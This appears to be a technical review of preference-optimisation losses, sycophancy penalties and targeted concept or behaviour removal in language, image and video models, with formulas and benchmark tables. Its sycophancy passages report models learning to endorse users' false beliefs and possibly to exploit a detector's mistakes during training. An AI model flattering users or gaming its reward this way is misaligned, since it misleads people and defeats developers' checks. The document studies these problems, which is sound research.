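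Yuan and colleagues observed likelihood displacement in Llama-3 8B on a public set of summary comparisons, where the margin between the winning and losing summaries grew while the log-probabilities of both fell. In Mistral 7B, on the same data, both log-probabilities rose. This is a different problem, and it is worse for developers whose losing examples are unsafe answers, because the model becomes more likely to produce them.

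The summaries in these runs had log-probabilities between roughly −150 and −105, so no user was likely to see that exact text. A fall in the winner's probability still matters if it extends to similar outputs, which it probably does, since the same weights produce them. It also matters only if the winner is worth keeping, and Yuan and colleagues have in mind winners that people wrote as demonstrations or that a stronger model supplied.

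Diffusion models have the same weakness, with denoising error in place of probability. Recent systems still use an objective of this form. *JavisDiT++* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to generate video and sound together, and computes a separate gap for each.

### Why winner and loser move together

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a change to the weights raises each one fastest. DPO moves the weights along $g_w-g_l$. To a first approximation, Yuan and colleagues show, one step changes the log-probabilities by

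$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w|x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l|x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

with $C>0$. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ appears in both expressions because pushing the loser down also pulls on the winner, and pushing the winner up also lifts the loser. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

Let $\kappa$ be the cosine of the angle between the winner's gradient $g_w$ and the loser's gradient $g_l$. The winner's log-probability falls whenever $\kappa\|g_l\|>\|g_w\|$. This requires the loser's gradient to be more than twice as long as the winner's when $\kappa=0.5$, but only about 5% longer when $\kappa=0.95$. Yuan and colleagues often found the loser's gradient to be longer, which explains why both log-probabilities tend to fall together.

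Two responses have more similar gradients when they share text. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so responses that open with the same sentence share a large part of their gradients. Yuan and colleagues prove, for simplified models, that the inner product of the gradients grows as the responses share more similar tokens. They also cite Pal and colleagues, who observed earlier that DPO lowers the preferred response's probability when the two responses differ by only a few edits. This is a drawback of using matched pairs, since the gradients of a well-matched pair are the hardest to separate.

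Pal and colleagues proposed fixing this with a loss that subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the winner drops below its probability under the reference model, in proportion to the drop. In the opening example the drop is 2, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.3-2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Any $\lambda$ above 0.15 makes the displaced outcome score worse than no training.

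### Deciding whether the winner should rise

Protecting the winning answer is a mistake if the model already writes better ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a dataset where the winning answers score 8 out of 10 and the losing answers score 6. A model that normally scores 9 gets worse if training makes those winning answers more likely. The example is realistic, since about 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained.

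Their answer, from 2024, was Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses in which the developer chooses the direction. Two versions, with $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the log-ratios of winner and loser against the reference, are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(\beta\rho_w)+\sigma(\beta\rho_l),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{down}}=\sigma(\beta\rho_w)-\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)$$

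APO-zero raises the likelihood of the winning output and lowers that of the losing one, which suits cases where the winner is better than the model's usual output. When the winner is worse than the model's usual output, APO-down is more suitable. It lowers the likelihood of both outputs, but lowers the loser's more.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on the four datasets they had built from the same prompts. They tested a checkpoint after each of 18 passes through the data. The table gives the average change in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, with the best checkpoint in brackets.

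| Where the winners come from | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | −0.74 (1.10) | −1.99 (0.80) | 0.64 (2.70) |
| Llama itself | 0.56 (4.00) | 0.02 (4.65) | 1.60 (3.65) |
| GPT-4-turbo, revising Llama's answer (CLAIR) | −1.68 (0.55) | 2.93 (7.65) | −5.22 (−1.05) |
| GPT-4-turbo, writing from scratch | −6.94 (−5.00) | −2.72 (−1.70) | −12.51 (−6.50) |

As predicted, the right anchor depends on how strong the winning responses are. APO-down works best when they are weak and does serious harm when they are strong, as in CLAIR. Changing only the loss on the same CLAIR pairs shifts the average result by eight points, which is good evidence that the objective itself matters.

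The size of the advantage over DPO is less certain. The well-known gain of 7.65 points comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which was selected using the same benchmark on which the gain was measured. On a later version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, the best CLAIR checkpoint gained 5.95 points with APO-zero and 5.05 with DPO.

The last row of the table suggests that the objective is not the full explanation. None of the contrastive losses worked well on those pairs, and fine-tuning on only the winners did better than all of them. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked likelihoods on held-out pairs, which moved in much the same way for both GPT-4-turbo datasets, although one dataset improved the model and the other damaged it. So a developer can make the likelihoods of the winner and loser move as intended and still teach the model the wrong difference.

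APO-zero also gives less control than its description suggests. Its gradient step is proportional to

$$\delta(\beta\rho_w)\,g_w-\delta(\beta\rho_l)\,g_l,\qquad \delta(u)=\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)$$

At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the two weights are equal and the step points in the same direction as DPO's. If entanglement lowers the winner's probability under DPO, it does so here too. The weights separate only as the log-ratios move away from zero. In the opening example, where the winner's log-ratio has fallen by 2 and the loser's by 5, the winner's weight is only 5% larger than the loser's. This fits the training runs of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, in which DPO followed APO-zero for the first steps and diverged later.

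### Balancing the two pushes

Equal weights are a choice, and a loss can make a different one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, observe that nearly every preference loss moves the weights along

$$a_w\,g_w-a_l\,g_l$$

The model and the data determine the two gradients. The loss determines only the positive numbers $a_w$ and $a_l$, which in DPO are always equal. Following the log-probabilities through a small step, Chen and colleagues find that the winner holds steady or rises while the loser holds steady or falls if

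$$\kappa\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{a_w}{a_l}\;\le\;\frac1\kappa\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

for $\kappa>0$, which is the usual case in fine-tuning. They call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both outputs become less likely, and above it both become more likely.

Suppose the winner's gradient has length 1, the loser's has length 1.5, and $\kappa=0.8$. The band then runs from 1.2 to 1.875. DPO's ratio of 1 is below it, so the winner falls by 0.2 and the loser by 1.05, in units of the step size. If the gradients were more alike, with $\kappa=0.99$, the band would run only from 1.485 to 1.515, and few losses would land inside it by chance.

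Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration to reach this band deliberately. It leaves the loss unchanged and rescales the two gradients during training so that the ratio equals $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the middle of the band. The rescaled gradients then have the same length, and Yuan and colleagues had suggested a similar normalisation. Computing full gradient lengths for every pair would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates them from the output layer and smooths them over time. On Mistral-7B it added less than half an hour to an 11-hour run.

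In the numerical example, calibration sets the ratio to 1.5. If the product of the two weights stays the same, the winner now rises by 0.24 and the loser falls by 0.37, only about a third as fast as under DPO. A ratio just above 1.2 would suppress the loser faster and still protect the winner, but Chen and colleagues aim for the middle because the ratio fluctuates from batch to batch.

Some losses stay in the band without help. DIL-BCE, for example, has separate terms for the winner and the loser, and the weight on each depends only on that response's own log-ratio. Once the loser's log-probability has dropped by 5, its weight has fallen from 0.5 to below 0.01, so training has little further effect on it. Separate terms don't guarantee that a loss stays in the band, though, since DDRO also has them and left it on Pythia-2.8B.

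Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without calibration on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised the average score of DPO from 24.3 to 36.4 and that of DDRO from 16.5 to 36.3. Loss functions that already scored about 36 barely changed, and on Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained half a point.

The two large gains call for some caution. Without calibration, DPO and DDRO had identical scores on three of the six benchmarks, and two of those scores were close to chance. Both models seem to have broken down in the same way, although the DPO model still solved 37.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, about as many as the models that had not broken down. Whatever the cause, calibration mainly improved runs that had gone badly wrong. These benchmarks also would not detect a subtler loss, such as when a model reasons as well as before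 but no longer makes jokes.

### One rejected token against several accepted ones

Entanglement comes from comparing whole responses, and the problem is much smaller at a single token position. A language model gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Raising one token's logit and lowering another's by the same amount always makes the first token more likely and the second less likely.

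*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) uses this in Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), a method for removing stock phrases. The name "Elara", for example, appears about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, as in human text.

Each training example is a text that stops where a banned phrase would begin. One example ends with "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token $r$ is "Elara", and the set $C$ of accepted tokens contains "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The examples come from the Antislop Sampler, a program that catches banned phrases during generation and tries other words.

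Write $s_j$ for the logit of token $j$ and $\Delta_c=s_c-s_r$ for the lead of an accepted token over the rejected one. The first part of the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=\frac{\sum_{c\in C}w_c\log\big(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_{c\in C}w_c},\qquad w_c=\min\!\Big(1,\max\!\Big(0,\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\Big)\Big)$$

The weight $w_c$ is 1 while the accepted token is less likely than the rejected one, shrinks as the accepted token becomes more likely, and reaches zero when its log-probability is higher by $m$. Once every accepted token reaches that margin, the example no longer contributes to the gradient. At the default $m=2$, each accepted token is then at least 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. With four accepted names, the rejected name "Elara" would have at most about a 3% chance. DPO has no such stopping point, because its gradient shrinks but never reaches zero.

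Two further terms act as anchors:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{target}}=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\big(|s_j-s_j^{\text{ref}}|-\tau,\,0\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{other}}=\frac1{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\big(s_j-s_j^{\text{ref}}\big)^2$$

$T$ contains the rejected and accepted tokens, and $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary. The first anchor lets logits in $T$ move by up to $\tau$ without penalty, while the second penalises any movement of logits in $N$. The full loss adds both anchors to $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$, each with its own weight.

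Both anchors compare logits, whereas RLHF would use a KL penalty on probabilities. Suppose "Elara" has a probability of 0.9, and training lowers its logit until the probability is 0.1. The combined probability of all other tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so each becomes nine times as likely, although none of their logits has changed. This is what the developers wanted, since the other names keep their relative odds. The penalty on the other tokens' logits is zero, whereas a KL penalty would be about 1.76 and would push those logits down.

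### FTPO and DPO on Gemma-3-12B

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with both methods on the same data, changing only the last five layers and the output layer. DPO used $\beta=0.1$ and one accepted token per example. They banned 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 patterns. GPT-5 then graded 1,000 stories from each model for coherence, repetition, grammar and overall quality. Claude Sonnet 4 graded stories of about 30,000 tokens for a separate long-form writing score. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

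| Training | Banned patterns removed, % | Writing quality | Long-form writing | Lexical diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 0.590 | 0.888 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 0.559 | 0.876 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 0.565 | 0.880 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 0.592 | 0.889 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 0.541 | 0.847 |
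| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6 | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 0.549 | 0.861 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 0.571 | 0.864 |

FTPO removed 83–92% of the banned patterns and lost less than 1% of the original writing quality. DPO removed 80–82%. Paech and colleagues report that it lost 6 to 15 points of quality, though their detailed results give 4.8 to 13.2. Its vocabulary also became much narrower as the list of bans grew, and its long stories deteriorated most.

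FTPO had side effects too. With 2,000 bans, the model's MMLU score fell by 3.1 percentage points and its long-form score by 3.8. Oddly, the larger lists did less harm on both tests, and Paech and colleagues do not explain why.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO. Both models were trained until they ranked 85% of the examples correctly, but in a separate experiment with 1,000 bans, DPO's writing began to deteriorate sharply once it ranked about 40% correctly. With $\beta=1$, which holds the model closer to the reference, DPO lost less than 1% of its quality and removed 74.7% of the banned patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO on the same data. It is fairer to say that DPO can either preserve the writing or remove most of the stock phrases, while FTPO comes much closer to doing both.

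A model that avoids "tapestry" should still be able to write about tapestries. Paech and colleagues also tested for this desirable behaviour by asking for short stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. They report that their methods allowed the phrase when the prompt required it.

Results on other models were mixed. Mistral-Small lost 89% of its banned patterns and its writing improved slightly. Llama-3.3-70B was more prone to repetition, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which suppressed 66% of the banned patterns.

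### Loosening and tightening the anchor

The clearest evidence for this view comes from an experiment by Paech and colleagues, who kept the data fixed and varied parts of the FTPO loss. They trained on up to 10,000 examples, stopping early if the model ranked 95% of them correctly.

| Loss | Writing quality | Banned patterns removed, % | Accepted logits | Rejected logits | Other logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
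| Default | 67.9 | 84.5 | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
| Margin raised from 2 to 16 | 19.6 | 98.2 | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No anchor on target logits | 39.7 | 94.5 | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Strong anchor on target logits | 69.7 | 55.9 | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

The last three columns give the average change from the reference. With a margin of 16, the preference term hardly ever switched off, and the model ended up repeating single words.

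The run without a target anchor is more informative. The accepted tokens gained 5.4 relative to the rejected one, almost the same as the 5.2 they gained by default. By the measure DPO uses, the two models had learned about equally well, but the one trained without the anchor had lost over 40% of its writing quality. All its logits had fallen by about 3 or more. An equal shift in every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the fall alone can't explain the loss of quality. The logits probably changed unevenly, at these positions or elsewhere in the text, in ways the averages don't show.

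With the strong anchor, writing quality was the best of the four, but nearly half the banned patterns remained, and the model never ranked more than 74% of examples correctly. Removing an ingrained habit requires large changes to the probabilities of the model's most likely tokens, and an anchor strong enough to prevent all damage also prevents those changes.

### A limit on sycophancy

An anchor can also be a limit on one named behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and count a response as sycophantic if it endorses that belief. They look for the policy that is closest to the usual RLHF result, measured by KL divergence, while being no more likely than the base model to endorse the belief.

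Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. With $\beta$ as in the RLHF objective, the solution is

$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)A(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \lambda(x)=\max\!\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base model's endorsing responses, and $m_0$ is the same average over the rest. In other words, developers run ordinary RLHF and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of every response that endorses the false belief. If RLHF would not have increased such responses anyway, the penalty is zero.

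Suppose the base model endorses a false belief 30% of the time and $m_1$ is three times $m_0$. Ordinary RLHF raises the rate to 56%. A penalty of $\beta\log 3$, which is 0.11 when $\beta=0.1$, brings it back to 30%.

This solution is appealing because it leaves other learned behaviours alone. The KL divergence from the RLHF policy splits into two parts, one for the shares of endorsing and correcting responses and one for the probabilities within each group. The limit applies only to the shares, so the best policy keeps the probabilities within each group as RLHF set them. If RLHF taught the model to correct people clearly and kindly, those corrections keep their advantage over blunt ones. The penalty also doesn't apply when the user is right, so in theory the model remains as willing to accept a correct argument as it was after ordinary RLHF.

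In practice, somebody has to know which beliefs are false, and a detector has to recognise when a response endorses them. Shapira and colleagues expect the detector to be the weak point. People often imply a belief through how they frame a question, and a model in training can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The proof also assumes the developer can choose the response probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all users, so a penalty for agreeing with users who are wrong could easily make it agree less with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model this way, so nobody knows how much of the theoretical precision would carry over to a real network.

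Their diagnosis partly supports the rival view that the training data are at fault. They used public reward models to score 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts. On 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average. They trace this bias to the people who supplied the preferences. The penalty compensates for it during training because removing it from the data is often infeasible.

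### What an anchor leaves unprotected

The anchors in APO-zero and reward calibration protect only the winner, which helps if the winner shows the behaviour people want to keep. In the dancer's case, the winners were mostly calm clips. A loss that reliably raised their probability would have made the model's videos calmer still, and likelihood displacement might even have slowed the damage.

FTPO's anchors cover the whole vocabulary, but only at positions where a banned phrase was about to begin. They do not directly constrain the model's predictions in the middle of a knowledge question, which may be why the MMLU score could fall by three points while the anchored logits barely moved.

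Developers could extend an anchor by adding examples of lively movement, or of a model conceding to a good argument, and penalising any change on those examples. But they would first have to anticipate which behaviours they might lose. And where the same weights produce both the artifact and the wanted behaviour, preserving the behaviour will make the artifact harder to remove, much as the strong anchor made stock phrases harder to remove.

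## The view that the change should be confined to certain weights or directions

A network uses the same weights for everything it generates, so an update meant to remove stock phrases or deformed limbs also changes weights that other behaviours depend on. An anchor on the outputs limits the side effects but doesn't control which weights change. Some researchers would change only the weights, or combinations of weights, that produce the artifact. Paech and colleagues did a crude version of this when they trained only the last layers of their language models.

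### Fisher information

To protect a behaviour this way, one has to know which weights it depends on. Developers first collect a *preservation set* $K$, meaning prompts or examples of behaviour they want to keep. The reference model answers each prompt, and a program computes how steeply the log-probability of the answer changes as each weight $\theta_i$ moves. The Fisher information of a weight is the average square of that slope:

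$$F_i=\mathbb E_{x\sim K,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

If $F_i$ is close to zero, the weight can move a little without affecting the model's answers to these prompts. The Fisher-weighted penalty makes movement expensive where $F_i$ is large:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{remove}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{i}^{\mathrm{ref}})^2$$

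Here $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{remove}}$ is whatever loss is used to remove the artifact. The method is called elastic weight consolidation and comes from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's traditional methods.

Suppose moving either of two weights by one unit shrinks the artifact by one unit. The behaviour worth keeping depends heavily on the first weight ($F_1=9$) and slightly on the second ($F_2=1$), and the damage to it is measured as $\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\delta_i^2$, where $\delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ moves. To remove one unit of the artifact, plain gradient descent moves each weight by half a unit, which does damage of 1.25. With the Fisher penalty, each weight moves in inverse proportion to its $F_i$, so the first moves 0.1 and the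 second 0.9. This removes the same amount of the artifact but reduces the damage to 0.45. If only the first weight affects the artifact, however, it has to move the whole unit, and the damage is 4.5 with or without the penalty.

For small changes, this penalty approximates a KL penalty on the preservation set. The full approximation has a term for every pair of weights, but the Fisher penalty keeps only the terms for single weights, because a matrix with a row and a column for each of several billion weights is too large to store. Without the other terms, the penalty can discourage harmless changes. For example, if a behaviour depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't affect it, but the penalty is the same as if both had risen by that amount.

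### Gradient projection

Gradient projection handles this case because it protects directions, meaning particular combinations of weight changes, instead of single weights. Sun and colleagues apply it to safety training, which often makes a language model less capable. They compute the gradient of the loss on several small datasets of general ability, such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$. Each safety gradient $g$ then loses the part that lies along any of them:

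$$\tilde g=g-U(U^\top g)$$

Suppose the wanted behaviour depends on the sum of two weights and the removal gradient is $(3,1)$. Subtracting the part that changes the sum, $(2,2)$, leaves a projected gradient of $(1,-1)$. A small step along it leaves the sum unchanged, but at the same learning rate the artifact shrinks only a fifth as fast. The protected directions shift during training, so Sun and colleagues recompute them at intervals.

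In tests on supervised safety training followed by DPO, projection raised the average gain across benchmarks from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages alone don't show how much general ability the projection preserved, because they combine general ability with safety.

The guarantee is also only first-order, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, and it holds only for very small steps and the chosen datasets. If the model is already near the minimum of a reference loss, there is almost no gradient to project away, and the damage comes from the curvature of the loss. The projection does not account for this curvature, which the Fisher penalty estimates. The projection also discards any part of the safety update that would have improved the wanted behaviour.

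### Seven methods on the same tasks

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways to teach a model a task while keeping it aligned, meaning well-behaved in general. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the change to medicine, since such training tends to produce harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. Their preservation set contained about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

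Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but worsened performance on the medical task. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the same examples and from DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

The second experiment is closer to the problem of flattery. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model improved at arithmetic, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could correct when asked directly. This is behavioural coupling, because no training example showed the assistant agreeing with a mistake. The preservation set contained corrections of false claims about capital cities.

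Here gradient projection best combined mathematical skill with resistance to sycophancy. The KL penalty also looked promising, as did a representation constraint, which penalises changes in the network's internal activations on the preservation set. The confidence intervals over six training runs were wide, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain.

The comparison only partly supports confining the update. Safe LoRA, which projects weight changes onto a subspace derived from the difference between a base model and its aligned version, did worse than the other plotted methods on the medical task and poorly on sycophancy. O-LoRA, which keeps the changes for different tasks in perpendicular subspaces, did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their plots. They did not test a Fisher-weighted penalty. The simple KL penalty, which does not limit the update to particular weights,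 was among the better methods in both experiments.

A trade-off between task performance and alignment remained in both settings. A projection can protect only the directions identified from its examples, so the content of the preservation set also mattered. Only examples about common divisors, not those from more distant subjects, prevented sycophancy about common divisors.

### PAIR: erasing a concept from an image model

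Image models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare each new image with the one the original model would have made. Earlier erasure methods, such as Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), train the model to treat a prompt for the unwanted concept roughly as if it were empty, which gives the model no information about what to draw instead. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAIR, a method that supplies a replacement for every unwanted image.

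For nudity, Kim and colleagues generated 1,100 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used a classifier to discard those that did not show it. An editing model then clothed the person and left the rest of the scene unchanged. They kept the 1,000 pairs whose two images had the most similar structure. These pairs are matched, like the video clips that share their motion, but the training does not use a preference loss.

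Each training step adds noise to the unsafe image and runs the frozen original model on it twice. One run receives the safe image and its caption as guidance and estimates the noise as $\epsilon_{\mathrm{safe}}$. The other receives the unsafe image and caption and gives $\epsilon_{\mathrm{unsafe}}$. The model in training sees only the unsafe caption and learns to output

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{target}}=\epsilon_{\mathrm{safe}}-\eta\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{unsafe}}-\epsilon_{\mathrm{safe}}),\qquad \eta=7$$

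The target is the safe estimate moved further from the unsafe one by seven times the difference between them. A second phase uses only captions, without the guiding images, because users will supply only text.

Training changes about 0.05% of the parameters, in the cross-attention layers, where the image takes in information from the prompt. The original weight matrices stay frozen, and small adapters add a correction of low rank (one built from only four directions). The adapters have to start somewhere, and this is where Fisher information comes in. Kim and colleagues compute it for changes in the direction of each weight vector, leaving its length aside, once on the unsafe images ($\hat F^f$) and once on the safe ones ($\hat F^r$). Each row $i$ of a weight matrix then gets an importance score:

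$$I_i=\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{\hat F^f}{\hat F^r+\epsilon}\right)_{ij}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A row scores highly if the unsafe images depend on it much more than the safe ones do, and the adapters start in directions that emphasise such rows. Fisher information therefore sets the starting point here. It does not act as a penalty, so the adapters can drift elsewhere later.

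The table gives the results for nudity removal. FID compares generated images with real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts. Structure is the similarity between each new image and the original model's image for the same prompt.

| Method | Images still showing the concept, % | FID | CLIP score | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.00 | 17.56 | 26.48 | – |
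| ESD | 8.00 | 18.65 | 25.32 | 74.61 |
| SPM | 25.00 | 18.15 | 26.35 | 80.69 |
| RECE | 6.33 | 17.52 | 26.00 | 72.00 |
| Co-Erasing | 8.33 | 21.94 | 25.40 | 67.17 |
| AGE | 8.00 | 24.01 | 25.20 | 71.33 |
| PAIR | 2.67 | 16.93 | 25.10 | 75.11 |

PAIR removed the most unsafe content and had the best FID. Only SPM preserved more structure, but it left a quarter of the images unsafe. PAIR also had the lowest CLIP score of the methods compared, so the edit made the model somewhat worse at following ordinary prompts. Kim and colleagues also tested three sets of prompts designed to bring the concept back. PAIR resisted one set best, but RECE did better than PAIR on the other two.

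More data brought diminishing returns. The concept still appeared in 6.67% of images with 100 pairs, 3.33% with 500, 2.67% with 1,000 and 2.33% with 10,000. The pairs are also less essential than the method's name suggests. When Kim and colleagues replaced all 1,000 with faulty ones (identical images, or safe and unsafe swapped), the concept appeared in 11.33% of images, well below the original 51%. The captions evidently account for much of the reduction.

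Training the whole network with PAIR's objective gave a structure score of 75.07, practically the same as the 75.11 from small adapters in the cross-attention layers, which process the prompt. The adapters, however, reduced the remaining unsafe images from 6.67% to 2.67% and improved FID from 18.63 to 16.93. Structure depended more on where the adapters were placed. Adapters in every layer reduced the remaining unsafe images to 0.67%, but structure fell to 70.66. Placing them only outside cross-attention did similar harm to structure. Confining the adapters to cross-attention therefore preserved structure better, but removal was slightly weaker than with adapters in every layer.

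Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in their survey, *Generative Model Unlearning*, that excessive removal is most likely to affect content close to the target. On a benchmark in which Kim and colleagues erased 50 artistic styles one at a time, PAIR removed the target style in 98.98% of cases, and accuracy on the other styles was 90.32%. ESD's accuracy on the other styles was 80.97%. A gentler method reached 96.01% but removed the target only 60.82% of the time.

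### Choosing the weights again after every step

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRuST, a method that selects individual weights in the cross-attention layers. TRuST generates an image of the unwanted concept and computes how the CLIP score between the image and prompt would change with each weight. It updates only the weights whose gradient is more than two standard deviations above the average. The weights that meet this threshold change during training, so TRuST selects again after every update, whereas earlier methods selected once at the start.

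Unlike PAIR's ratio, this rule depends only on the unwanted concept, so a weight that matters equally to a hundred other concepts can still pass the threshold. Mansi and colleagues warn that suppressing these shared weights can cause unintended forgetting, and they add a loss on images of concepts to keep. Selecting weights narrows the edit, but wanted behaviour is protected mostly by this additional loss.

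### MUTE: removing one motion from a video

A single action is difficult to isolate in a video model because some parts of the model are used for all movement. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) demonstrated this on Wan2.1, a text-to-video model. Suppressing the signal that encodes each frame's position in time removed the unwanted action, but it also removed camera movement and all other motion. Blanking the verb in the cross-attention layers was more selective, weakening five of six actions while leaving the rest of the prompt intact.

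They then used ESD to train the cross-attention weights against each of the six actions. The training loss fell by about 97%, but by their measure three of the actions became no weaker or slightly stronger. The likely reason is classifier-free guidance, a standard procedure that runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and amplifies the difference, including any trace of the action that remains after training.

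Their own method, MUTE, leaves the weights alone and removes a direction from the network's output. At each denoising step, the network predicts a velocity $v$ for the prompt $c$ and again for a copy $\tilde c$ in which an average embedding replaces the motion word. The difference estimates what that word contributes:

$$d_t=v(x_t,t,c)-v(x_t,t,\tilde c),\qquad v_{\mathrm{erased}}=v(x_t,t,c)-\alpha\,M_t\odot d_t$$

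$M_t$ is the size of $d_t$ at each position in the video, divided by its maximum. It is near 1 where the word has the most influence, typically on the body performing the action, and much smaller in the background. The correction happens before guidance amplifies anything. If $d_t$ captured the motion exactly, $\alpha=1$ would be enough, but other words in the prompt carry some of the same information, so Liu and Zhang use $\alpha=5$.

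A model that compares video with text scored the presence of 20 actions, such as kicking and pushing. On Wan2.1 the average score fell by 1.24, compared with 1.09 for VideoEraser, the closest competitor, and 0.33 for ESD. On CogVideoX, a second video model, the average fell only from 0.90 to 0.61, and the score rose for six of the 20 actions.

Liu and Zhang attribute the difference to how the two models process text. Wan2.1 has separate layers in which the video attends to the prompt, so the effect of one word stays fairly contained. CogVideoX processes words and video as a single sequence in the same attention layers. Changing one word also affects how the other words and the video interact, so $d_t$ is more diffuse. The explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and no experiment isolates the effect of the attention design.

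The ablations weaken the case for a precise direction. On five of the actions, MUTE lowered the score by 1.84, and a random direction of the same size lowered it by 1.19. So about 65% of the measured effect came from simply disturbing the video, though the random direction also changed the picture less. Removing the spatial gate $M_t$ hardly affected the scores, but Liu and Zhang say the gate makes backgrounds visibly cleaner.

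Seventeen volunteers compared MUTE with VideoEraser and preferred MUTE in 57.9% of judgements on removing the action (VideoEraser won 12.1%) and 82.4% on visual quality. Liu and Zhang report that people in the corrected videos still move slightly and that the camera keeps its path, but they give no score for the remaining motion. That score would matter most to anyone trying to fix a dancer's limbs without stopping the dance. MUTE also needs a word in the prompt to blank, which is a problem for deformed limbs because users don't ask for them.

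### When both behaviours use the same direction

All these methods assume that the artifact and the wanted behaviour are at least partly separate inside the model. Let $c$ now be the cosine of the angle between their gradients. Projection shortens the removal gradient to $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its original length. To remove the same amount of the artifact as without projection, the weights must move 2.3 times as far when $c=0.9$ and 7.1 times as far when $c=0.99$. Effects that the projection ignores grow with the square of that distance, so at 0.99 they are about 50 times larger if the curvature is similar. At $c=1$ the projected update is zero. A Fisher penalty can't separate the two behaviours in that case either, and only determines how much of the artifact remains.

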